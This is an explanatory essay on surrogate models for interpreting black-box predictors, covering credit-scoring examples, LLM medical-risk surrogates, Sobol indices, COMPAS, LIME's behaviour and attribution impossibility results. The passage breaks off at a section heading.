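To keep the arithmetic short, suppose every borrower has either one card or three, in equal numbers, and the network's scores are as follows.

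| | One card | Three cards |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried (80%) | 29 | 31 |
| Self-employed (20%) | 31 | 29 |

A tree with four endpoints can reproduce this table exactly. Most tree-growing programs choose one split at a time. Splitting first on employment status wouldn't help, because both groups average 30, so the program starts with the number of cards. Borrowers with one card average 29.4 and those with three average 30.6. Splitting each branch by employment status then makes the tree perfect, and the analyst can see that the effect of cards reverses between the two employment groups.

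If the two groups were equally large, all four averages would be 30 and neither question would look useful. Bastani and colleagues' program stops when no split offers any gain, so with exact averages it would produce a tree with one endpoint that gives everybody a score of 30.

A tree can also fail to show the split for simpler reasons. The analyst may not have given it employment status as an input, or other inputs may matter so much more that the tree reaches its size limit before it uses cards, as in the example with an R² of 0.99.

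A tree with a formula at each endpoint needs only one split here, on employment status. The coefficient for cards is then +1 on one side and −1 on the other. But the program that builds the tree has to choose the right input to split on. Herbinger and colleagues tested four such programs on simulated data in which the slope of one input was +16, +8, 0 or −8, depending on a yes-or-no feature and on whether another input was above its average. A single linear formula would give a slope of about +4, which is wrong in all four regions. Two of the programs, SLIM and GUIDE, split on the inputs that determined the slope, and at one setting they produced exactly four endpoints in all 100 runs. The other two, MOB and CTree, tended to split on the input whose slope varied. Their trees had many more endpoints but lower fidelity.

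Bastani and colleagues' tree showed a pattern in the diabetes forest that an overall figure would have hidden. The tree had a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, in which several seemingly irrelevant diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection, led to a prediction of low risk. Among these patients, a diagnosis of abdominal pain had a correlation of −0.098 with high risk, compared with 0.008 across all patients. A physician suggested that patients with any of these diagnoses had at least seen a doctor recently and might have received advice on preventing diabetes.

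### Language models and simulated patients

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, applied the method to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They invented 20,000 patients by drawing random values for 20 risk factors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. They described each patient in a sentence, asked each model ten times for the patient's risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years, and fitted a linear formula to each model's answers. The three formulas had R² values between 0.683 and 0.876.

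According to these formulas, diabetes added 14.6 percentage points to the risk in GPT-4's answers, 8.3 in Claude's and 4.9 in Gemini's. The waist-to-hip ratio had little effect for either Claude or GPT-4, although Han and colleagues highlight that its coefficient was 9.3 times larger for Claude. Raising the ratio by 0.1, which is a large change, added only about 0.4 percentage points for Claude and 0.04 for GPT-4.

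In another experiment, they asked the models to estimate kidney function from age, sex, race and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Doctors used to calculate this with an equation that gave an estimate about 16% higher for Black patients than for white patients with the same test results, until a 2021 version dropped race. Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, had already tested four commercial models with questions about race in medicine, and Han and colleagues report that several of those models recommended the old race adjustment. The surrogates had R² values of 0.840 to 0.957, and in them, describing a patient as Black multiplied the estimate by 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini.

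These are good measurements of average behaviour. The researchers assigned race at random, so the coefficient can't reflect some other input that is correlated with race. They can conclude that, for similar patients and similarly worded prompts, GPT-4's estimates were about 15% higher on average for Black patients.

They go further when they describe the coefficients as the models' "encoded knowledge", or as the extent to which a model "perceives" each input. But the coefficients depend on what else is in the prompt, so there is no single number for how much weight GPT-4 gives to a patient's sex. When the prompt included all 20 risk factors, being male added 6.2 percentage points to the estimated risk of cardiovascular disease. When it included only eight standard ones, being male added 13.5 points, while the effect of treatment for high blood pressure fell from 9.0 points to 3.8. Perhaps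 GPT-4 used a patient's sex as a proxy for some of the missing information.

The linear formula also describes some patients poorly. For a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has normal test results, the formula fitted to GPT-4's answers gives a ten-year risk of about −11%. The models' own estimates tended to cluster around particular values, while the surrogates' estimates were smoothly spread. Han and colleagues count the smooth spread as an advantage, and it may be one for predicting disease, but it makes the surrogates worse at explaining the models because the clustering is part of the models' behaviour.

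Han and colleagues defend their explanations partly by showing that the surrogates predict real disease. Among 357,113 people in a British health database, the surrogate of GPT-4 ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard calculators, scoring 0.736 against their 0.727 and 0.720, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. These scores measure how accurately the surrogate predicts disease, but not how closely it matches GPT-4.

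The race coefficients are also averages, so they may hide differences between patients. Gemini's coefficient of 1.008 could mean that it raised its estimate by 0.8% for every Black patient, or that it applied the old 16% adjustment to about 5% of Black patients and none to the rest. A doctor would care which, since an estimate that is 16% too high can hide kidney disease. The researchers could find out by sending Gemini each patient's description twice, changing only the race, and comparing each patient's two estimates. They acknowledge that a surrogate with a badly chosen formula or set of inputs may show no bias even when the model is biased.

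## Can a surrogate show which inputs matter most?

When an analyst says that late payments "matter most" to the lender's network, she may mean association, which is how closely the score varies with the number of late payments across real borrowers. Or she may mean reliance, which is how much the score changes when she changes the number of late payments and holds every other input fixed.

An input can be strongly associated with a model's output even when the model does not rely on it. For example, the lender's reminder letters predict the score as well as late payments do, although the network does not use them. A surrogate learns association because it is fitted to examples of inputs and outputs. Whether it also shows reliance depends largely on how the inputs vary in those examples. Engineers who study a simulation can vary each input independently of the others, but a lender has to work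 with the combinations of inputs found among its borrowers.

### Sobol indices

Engineers often measure importance with Sobol indices, which give each input a share of the variance in the output. Suppose that the inputs vary independently and the output is Y. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate the index for Xᵢ, one fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages the output over all values of the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of Xᵢ. These averages form a curve, and the index is the variance of that curve divided by the output's total variance.

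The total index also counts the effects that Xᵢ has in combination with other inputs:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

This time one fixes all the other inputs, measures how much the output still varies as Xᵢ changes, and averages the result over many settings of the others. The total index is a measure of reliance, and there is a simple experiment for estimating it. Run the model on a random case, replace Xᵢ with a fresh random value, and run the model again. Tᵢ is half the average squared change in the output, divided by Var(Y). (The half is there because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.)

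### Why engineers use an emulator

That experiment takes many runs. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulator that estimates how much fuel a hybrid-electric aircraft would burn, given 12 design choices. Each run takes 2 to 5 minutes. Starting from 1,000 random designs and changing each of the 12 inputs in turn would take 13,000 runs, or 18 to 45 days. Saves and colleagues instead fitted an emulator to 300 runs, which take 10 to 25 hours. Its error on 700 other runs was 1.42%, and it is so fast that the number of queries hardly matters.

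They used the emulator to rank the inputs in two ways. One was the variance of each input's average-effect curve, which is the numerator of the first-order index when inputs are independent. The other was the average size of each input's SHAP values, which divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The pressure ratio of the fans and the sweep angle of the wings ranked highest. Four inputs, including three that describe the shape of the horizontal tail, contributed less than 1%.

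The choice of electrical layout ranked notably higher by SHAP values than by the curves. Layouts have no natural order, so the researchers used a rule of thumb based on the curve's range instead of its variance. They trust the SHAP ranking more because it treats all inputs alike.

The choice of surrogate could have changed the ranking too. Fuel use fell as the sweep angle increased to about 30 degrees, and rose beyond that. A surrogate with one coefficient per input would have understated the importance of sweep, because the fall and the rise partly cancel out.

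Some simulations also give a different result each time they run. In a second study, Saves and colleagues emulated a simulation of residential segregation in which households move at random when they are unhappy with their neighbours. They ran the simulation five times at each of 200 settings and averaged the results, which made random variation less likely to look like the effect of an input.

### Why small errors do little harm

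An emulator's slopes can be wrong even when its R² is close to 1, but first-order indices depend on averages, which are much more reliable. At each value of Xᵢ, the error in the emulator's average-effect curve is the average of the emulator's errors over the other inputs. Averaging can't increase the mean square of the errors, so the curve's root-mean-square error is at most r, the root-mean-square error of the emulator itself. It is usually smaller because positive and negative errors cancel.

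The standard deviation of the curve can therefore be wrong by at most r. Dividing by the standard deviation of the target's output gives

| √Sᵢ (emulator) − √Sᵢ (target) | ≤ √(1 − R²),

if both indices use the target's variance as the denominator. For example, suppose R² is 0.99, so that the limit is 0.1. If the emulator gives one input an index of 0.36 and another an index of 0.04, the target's index for the first is between 0.25 and 0.49, and for the second between 0.01 and 0.09. The emulator must have ranked the two correctly. With an R² of 0.9 the limit is 0.32, and the ranking is no longer certain.

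This holds only if the analyst measures R² on the same distribution of inputs that she uses for the indices.

### An interaction that the surrogate leaves out

The same limit applies to total indices, since subtracting an average can't enlarge a mean square either. But a surrogate that can't represent interactions may use up the whole allowance. Take the target

f = 3a + bc,

where a, b and c are independent and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of 3a is 9 and the variance of bc is 1, so the output has a variance of 10.

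Suppose the analyst fits an additive surrogate, which is a sum of separate curves for a, b and c. For any value of b, the average of bc over all values of c is zero, so the best curve for b is flat. The best curve for c is flat for the same reason. The best additive surrogate is therefore 3a, and its R² is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

| Input | First-order index in the target | Total index in the target | Either index in the surrogate |
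|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The surrogate correctly shows that b and c have no average effect, but it misrepresents how much the target's output depends on them. If a is 0 and c is 2, raising b from −1 to 1 raises the target's output from −2 to 2, a change of more than one standard deviation, while the surrogate's output stays at 0.

An analyst who had the target's first-order indices would notice that they add up to only 0.9, and that interactions must account for the rest. The surrogate's indices add up to 1, so they give no such warning. Her only clue is the R² of 0.9. It does limit how much she can have missed: when inputs are independent, an input that the surrogate leaves out has a total index of at most 1 − R². Here b and c are exactly at that limit. (A low limit doesn't prove that the target never uses an input, since an input that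 matters enormously in a few rare cases can have a tiny index.)

### When inputs move together

Suppose the target uses only a, so that f = a, and another input b has a correlation of 0.95 with a. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The surrogate 0.95b has an R² of 0.95², or about 0.90. It approximates the target well, but an analyst would wrongly conclude from it that only b matters.

A surrogate that averages the two inputs does even better, with an R² of 0.975. The formula that returns a would get a perfect score, so an analyst who had both inputs and exact outputs would find it. In practice, she may not have a in her data, or the type of surrogate she uses may not be able to express that formula. She then has to choose among surrogates that all make some errors, and the best of them may use b to compensate for errors in how it models a.

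Sobol indices don't help here, because they require independent inputs. For this target, the formulas give a first-order index of 0.90 for b, although the target doesn't depend on b. The total index for a is only 0.10, because a can hardly vary once b is fixed.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting a range instead of a single figure. The analyst considers every model of a given type that predicts well enough, and finds the highest and lowest importance any of them gives an input. In this example, among linear surrogates with an R² of at least 0.9, the range for b runs from none of the importance to all of it, so the data can't determine how much b matters.

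Saves and colleagues recommend something similar for emulators. They fit several kinds and check whether these rank the inputs alike, since equally accurate emulators can rank them differently. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because different surrogates can miss the same effect. For example, every good additive surrogate of 3a + bc would give b and c next to no importance.

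### Twelve ways to imitate a random forest

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, tested how often a surrogate that imitates a random forest well also uses the same inputs. They trained forests of 500 trees on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets, and applied up to 12 methods to each forest. They compared each method's predictions with the forest's, and the inputs each method used with those used by the forest's individual trees.

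The methods that best matched the forest's predictions were often not the ones that best matched which inputs mattered most to it. SLIM, which builds a tree with a formula at each endpoint, had the closest predictions on 23 of the 28 real datasets with a numerical outcome. A method that picks the most typical tree in the forest matched the forest best on inputs, but its predictions were comparatively far from the forest's. In two of the simulations, this method ranked first on inputs and last on predictions. In the simulations with straight-line effects, linear formulas were among the closest on predictions but matched the forest poorly on inputs.

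One exception was node harvest, which averages many overlapping rules. It did well on both counts in the simulations with numerical outcomes, but failed to run on more than half of the real datasets with such outcomes. Another was the typical tree, which was best on both counts in a simulation of digit recognition.

One simulation had 100 inputs, of which only 8 affected the outcome. The other 92 were noise.

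| Method | Relevant inputs used (of 8) | Noise inputs used (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 8 | 22 |
| Most typical tree | 8 | 92 |
| Node harvest | 7 | 0 |
| SIRUS (a short list of frequent rules) | 6 | 0 |
| RuleFit (rules plus linear terms) | 5 | 0 |

Node harvest also had the closest predictions in this simulation. Mairhöfer and colleagues count it as the best explanation here because it found most of the relevant inputs and no noise. That is useful for learning what affects the outcome, but it doesn't describe the forest accurately. The typical tree, which comes from the forest itself, used all 92 noise inputs. This can happen because the program that grew the forest considered only 10 randomly chosen inputs at each split, and about 42% of the time all 10 would be noise.

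A better comparison would measure how much the forest's output changes with each input. Mairhöfer and colleagues recorded only which inputs appeared, and an input can appear in many trees but have little effect on their average. For SLIM, which had the closest predictions, they counted the inputs used for splitting but not those in the formulas at the endpoints. Their figures therefore can't show how well SLIM's inputs matched the forest's.

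### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported, partly on the evidence of a surrogate, that the program was biased against Black defendants.

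ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* fits a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The regression estimates the chance that COMPAS would rate someone medium or high risk instead of low. Its inputs are race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. ProPublica concluded from the coefficient for race that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

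The 45% figure applies to men aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and didn't reoffend. The coefficients imply that a white man in this group had an 18% chance of a higher score and a Black man had a 26% chance. With ten prior offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, so the Black man's is only 10% higher.

COMPAS can't rely on race directly. Its scores come from a questionnaire with 137 questions, and ProPublica notes that none of them is about race. The coefficient for race must therefore reflect inputs that COMPAS does use, such as answers about work or family. It could also reflect flaws in the surrogate.

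Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that one such flaw is the way ProPublica handled age. They worked out the effect of age from the lowest scores. According to Northpointe's guide, only a person's age and age at first arrest can lower the score, and everything else can only raise it. The lowest score at any given age should therefore belong to someone with no criminal history who has just been arrested for the first time. Plotting these lowest scores against age shows what age contributes, even though the researchers lacked many of the questionnaire answers. (They had to assume that such people were in the data at most ages, which they could check only in part.)

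The plot was curved, although the guide's formula implies a straight line. The raw score fell by 0.056 points a year until age 33, by 0.033 a year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. ProPublica had sorted people into three age groups and treated everyone in a group as if they were the same age. By this estimate, the score falls by about 0.84 points across the group aged 25 to 45. Race was correlated with age in these data. If the Black defendants in an age group were younger on average than the white ones, the regression would attribute some of the effect of youth to race.

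Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. Adding race reduced the root-mean-square error only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for the most accurate of the flexible models. They concluded that, beyond age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race or proxies for it.

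Their criticism of ProPublica is sound. An accurate surrogate that uses race doesn't show that COMPAS depends on race, just as a surrogate that uses b doesn't show that the target uses b. But their conclusion has a similar weakness, because a fairly large effect can produce only a small gain in accuracy. As a rough calculation, suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and race adds the same amount to every Black defendant's score. The linear model's improvement then corresponds to a gap of at least 0.22 points, about the effect of being four years younger for a defendant under 33.

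Both sides also lacked important inputs. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the scores. They point out that a surrogate will use any correlation between the inputs it has and the ones it lacks, so its coefficients may be quite different from the target's. For example, its coefficient for race may reflect the missing answers about jobs.

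Northpointe raised two more problems of this kind in its reply, which Rudin and colleagues discuss in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Rudin and colleagues had compared models with and without age as an input to test whether their curve captured the whole effect of age. Northpointe objected that both kinds of model included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age. Rudin and colleagues answered that they couldn't find any dependence on age at first arrest by itself.

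Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. The researchers had found surprisingly little connection between the general score and criminal history, but the connection became somewhat clearer when they counted arrests instead. A surrogate can easily understate the importance of an input if the analyst measures it differently from the target model.

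Northpointe seems to have conceded the point about the shape of the age curve. It said the formula in its guide was an informal description that left out transformations of the inputs.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* also applies its range of importance to race and sex in COMPAS. The range contains COMPAS's true figure if at least one of the accurate models considered depends on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS does. This assumption is weaker than ProPublica's assumption that a particular formula is right, but nobody outside the company can check either one.

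### Changing the target's inputs

We can measure how much the target relies on an input more directly by changing that input and comparing the target's outputs. For f = 3a + bc, replacing b with fresh random values gives b a total index of 0.1, which the additive surrogate missed. For f = a, replacing b doesn't change the output, however strongly b is correlated with a.

Changing one input and scoring again requires access to the target, which neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues had. But Northpointe says the agencies using its tools have full access to the scoring process. Such an agency could score the same questionnaire twice, changing only the answer to one question, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job paying more than the minimum wage. Repeating this for many defendants would show how much the score relies on that answer. The agency could then compare how Black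 and white defendants tend to answer the question.

With a slow simulation, engineers can run most of the analysis on the emulator and check the important results on the simulator. Saves and colleagues say that calculating SHAP values on the simulator itself would be infeasible, since each design would take thousands of runs. A rough check of the total indices needs far fewer. Running 100 designs and then changing each of the 12 inputs once in each design would take 1,300 runs, or two to five days.

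Changing one input at a time can produce cases that would never occur. When a and b have a correlation of 0.95, they differ by more than 1 in only about 1 in 640 real cases. If the analyst replaces b with a random value from another case, they differ by more than 1 in 48% of cases. For the lender, this could produce a borrower with no late payments and five letters about late payments.

The target does produce these outputs for such cases, but they may have little to do with its outputs for real people. Suppose a network returns a whenever a and b differ by less than 1, and a + 5 otherwise. The test would make b look very important because nearly half of the altered cases trigger the extra 5 points, even though b almost never matters in real cases. Saves and colleagues warn of the same problem in engineering, where changing one part of a tightly connected system can result in a machine that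 is physically impossible.

The analyst can avoid this by replacing b only with values that occur alongside similar values of a. But then the values of correlated inputs can change only a little. If she tests a in the same way on the target f = a, she gets an index of 0.10, although a is the only input the target uses. The index is low because it measures only how much a adds for someone who already knows b.

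The better test depends on what she wants to know. A borrower with no late payments and five letters is a good test case for finding out whether the network uses letters at all. To learn how much letters affect the scores of the lender's actual applicants, she should keep to realistic changes and report how far she could vary each input.

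## Can a surrogate explain a single decision and say what would change it?

Borrower E, whom the lender refused with a score of 44, wants to know why this application failed and what would get the next one accepted, and probably doesn't care which inputs matter most across all borrowers. Analysts often use a local surrogate both to explain the refusal and to suggest what would change it. The explanation depends heavily on which neighbourhood around E's application they choose. They can check the suggestion by running the network once on the changed application.

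### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which follows the same steps as the local surrogate for borrower E but also works on texts and images. LIME first divides the case into parts a person can recognize, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and makes altered copies by removing some parts at random. For an image, it greys out patches. It then runs the target on every copy and fits a linear formula with only a few terms, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

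In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts each copy keeps. The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to zero for formulas with at most K terms and to infinity for all others. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so they first choose K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fit the formula using only those parts.

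"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words with large coefficients in the surrogate included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. An analyst who doubts this explanation can delete "Posting" from the post and run the classifier again.

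Ribeiro and colleagues point out cases that LIME can't handle. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch of the image can explain the label, because the sepia is everywhere. If the target model curves sharply even close to the case, a linear formula may not fit, so they suggest reporting how well the formula fits along with the explanation.

### The width of the neighbourhood

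Someone has to choose σ, and the choice can reverse the explanation. Take the rippled line from earlier, f(x) = x + 0.02 sin(100x), at x = π/100, or about 0.031. The slope there is −1. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to f and weights the points around x by a bell curve with standard deviation s. Given enough points, the slope of her line is

1 − 2 exp(−5000s²).

| Width s | Slope of the surrogate | R² in that neighbourhood |
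|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 0.01 | −0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

With the narrowest neighbourhood she would report that raising x lowers the output, and with the widest she would report the opposite. Both reports are right, but for changes of different sizes, since raising x by 0.001 lowers f and raising it by 0.05 raises f. She can use R² to avoid the widths in between, where the fit is poor, but not to choose between the two good fits. That choice depends on how large a change she is asking about.

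Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates at a range of widths instead of looking for a single correct width. For their crescent-shaped data, they fitted 500 surrogates at each width, using a fresh sample of 200 points for every surrogate. This showed at which widths a coefficient changed sign and how much of the variation was due to chance.

Methods also differ in where they place the neighbourhood. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares six of them on the same case. LIME samples around the case itself, while GSLS first finds the nearest point where the decision flips and samples around that. For a refused borrower, GSLS therefore describes the border between refusal and acceptance, which may be some distance from the borrower's own case. For one prediction in the paper, LIME's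 explanation conflicts with that of KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by fitting a weighted linear surrogate. The paper argues that researchers have proposed methods without first defining what question each should answer.

Many of the neighbours may describe people who could not exist. Burger made altered copies of people in a US census dataset by adding random noise to five numbers, including age, working hours, capital gains and capital losses. About 73% of the copies broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain can't be negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between the inputs did no better. A rate near 73% is expected because most people in the data have no capital gains or losses, and adding noise to those two zeros makes at least one of them negative about three times in four. A surrogate fitted to such copies mostly describes the target's outputs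 for impossible people.

LIME's default procedure for tables avoids this problem by staying within the range of the training data. But it draws each input separately, so it can produce combinations of values that no real person has.

### What the coefficients mean

That default procedure divides the values of each input into four bins with equal numbers of training cases, and records only whether an altered copy falls in the same bin as the original, so its coefficients aren't slopes. If the target simply adds up the effects of its inputs, an input's coefficient is its average effect in the original's bin minus its average effect in the other three.

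Suppose a target adds half a point to a borrower's score for each percentage point of income spent on debt. In the four bins, borrowers spend an average of 10%, 30%, 34% and 46%, which adds 5, 15, 17 and 23 points. For a borrower in the second bin, LIME compares 15 with the average of 5, 17 and 23, which is also 15. The coefficient is therefore zero, and an analyst might tell the borrower that debt made no difference. But cutting debt payments by 10 percentage points of income would lower the score by 5 points.

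*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. An input that the target never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and small changes to the target produce only small changes in the explanation. But the explanation depends only on which bins the case's values fall into, so it can change completely when a value crosses the edge of a bin. The paper also reports artefacts that could mislead a reader when the target is built from decision trees.

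In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a version that weights copies by their actual distance from the original. For the target 10x₁ − 10x₂, which depends equally strongly on both inputs, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not. They conclude that users shouldn't take the size of the coefficients too seriously.

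Theory is more favourable for images and text, where the parts are either present or absent. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that if the target is smooth, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its integrated gradients, which average the target's slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its other results cover only simple shape detectors and linear models. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that the explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

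### Would a second run agree?

LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as one source of uncertainty. The problem gets worse in narrow neighbourhoods, because nearly all the copies are then too far away to get much weight. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples that is enough to make LIME's explanations stable. That number contains the factor exp(4/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the factor by about 160,000. Fewer samples may be enough in practice, but a narrower neighbourhood still needs more of them.

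In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured how much explanations varied between runs. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then explained its predictions for 120 people. LIME, run five times on each person with 5,000 altered copies, was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. The comparison isn't entirely fair to LIME, because each KernelSHAP explanation used about 60,000 evaluations of the forest (1,500 combinations of inputs with 40 background cases each).

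Patel then rounded people's ages to between three and ten distinct values before passing them to the forest. In four of the six versions tested, LIME's coefficient for age changed no more than it did between ordinary runs. Without that comparison, someone could easily have mistaken the noise for an effect of rounding. The local R² stayed about the same even when the coefficients changed, so it did not reveal the changes. The ranking of the inputs was much more stable than the coefficients.

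Running LIME several times is therefore a sensible minimum. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also compares each explanation with those of neighbouring cases, which can reveal abrupt changes between similar cases that repeated runs on one case would miss. Neither test can show that an explanation is right. *Regional Explanations* (2026) finds that LIME struggles to detect which inputs matter locally when a target follows different formulas in different regions, and LIME could make the same mistake on every run.

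### Curved surrogates

If a straight line fits badly, one remedy is to use a surrogate that can bend. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) built formulas from hinge functions, such as max(0, x − t), which is flat up to t and then rises. They also drew samples directly from the neighbourhood, as the earlier method LEMON does, instead of sampling widely and giving distant ones little weight.

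They tested their method, HF-LIME, on five datasets with three kinds of target and six neighbourhood widths. Its root-mean-square error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average and 32% lower than LEMON's. For a random forest trained on diabetes data, the error in the narrowest neighbourhood fell from 0.072 with LIME to 0.009 with HF-LIME. LEMON fits a straight line, as LIME does, but cut LIME's error by 47%, so much of HF-LIME's gain over LIME comes from better sampling. LEMON did better than HF-LIME in two of the 90 combinations tested and tied with it in five.

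These are improvements in fidelity, and Shrestha and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations identified the right inputs. A better fit can also make the explanation harder to extract. They calculate an input's importance by aggregating the coefficients of its hinges. If they add these coefficients, an input with a linear effect could get an importance of zero, because the line x − t equals max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x), whose coefficients are 1 and −1. Plotting the fitted curve would be safer.

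### What would have changed the decision?

In the analyst's local formula for borrower E, the score rises by 0.3 points for each percentage point of income that goes on debt payments. E can't undo the two late payments, so the analyst looks for a level of debt payments that would bring the score below 40. At 10% of income the formula gives 39.5, and she advises E to cut debt payments to that level.

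But the network's score stops falling once debt payments are below 15% of income.

| E's debt payments | Surrogate's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44 | 44 |
| 20% | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 15% | 41 | 41 |
| 10% | 39.5 | 41 |

If the analyst sampled only borrowers with debts between 20% and 30%, her surrogate had perfect fidelity there. E could spend a year paying off debts and be refused again. She could have found this out in a moment by changing 25% to 10% on E's form and running the network. (That tells her only how this network would treat the new form. The lender might replace the network before E reapplies, and how the change would affect E's ability to repay is a separate question.)

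Checking a proposal protects E from bad advice, but it doesn't find the good options the surrogate missed. To find those, the analyst has to search the network itself. With 20 inputs and five possible values for each, there are about 95 trillion combinations. But people mostly want to know about small changes, and there are only 3,120 ways to change one or two inputs. She can run all of them unless the network is very slow or charges for each query. For larger changes, a surrogate is a good way to choose which combinations to test.

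### A theorem about attributions

Some analysts use attributions, the numbers a method assigns to each input, instead of the surrogate's predictions to infer what would change a decision. If debt has a positive attribution, they assume more debt would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that for a large family of methods, such inferences can be no better than guessing.

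For example, suppose a network adds up the effects of its inputs, and SHAP compares E with a single borrower who spends 45% of income on debt but is otherwise identical. The network scores E at 44 and the other borrower at 50, so SHAP's attribution for debt is 44 − 50 = −6. It would be −6 whether the score rises steadily from 25% to 45% or first falls and then rises steeply. In the first case E should reduce debt a little, but in the second a small reduction would make the score worse. Since the attribution is the same in both cases, no rule for interpreting it would let us tell the two networks apart.

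The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the target's output for this case minus its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the target is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole target.
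- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and some baseline cases lie outside the range the user is asking about, within a wider interval of possible values.
- The possible targets include models that behave in either of the ways the user wants to distinguish within that range, and are made of straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this for many such questions.
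- The user draws a conclusion from the attributions alone.

Any rule for deciding between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, has a lowest chance of being right across all the rising models and a lowest chance across all the falling ones. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

This is a worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the attribution and the slope have different signs for between 25% and 50% of models.

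The theorem covers SHAP, including KernelSHAP to the extent that it computes SHAP values accurately, even though KernelSHAP fits a local linear surrogate. LIME isn't covered, because it doesn't satisfy both completeness and linearity. That doesn't make it reliable, as the rippled line shows. In tests on networks trained on eight datasets, SHAP was close to guessing almost everywhere at telling whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets it was close to guessing too. (These tests used a version of LIME without bins, and only 100 samples per explanation.)

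Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and querying the target, but this can take many queries. In one example, they ask whether changing ten inputs by up to 5% can change a model's output by more than 1%, assuming the output can't change faster than the inputs. A test using about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

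*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear. In the lender example, one network might use late payments and an equally accurate one might use reminder letters. If the lender switches networks, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The lender can avoid this by leaving the two inputs tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

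### Surrogates trained on edited text

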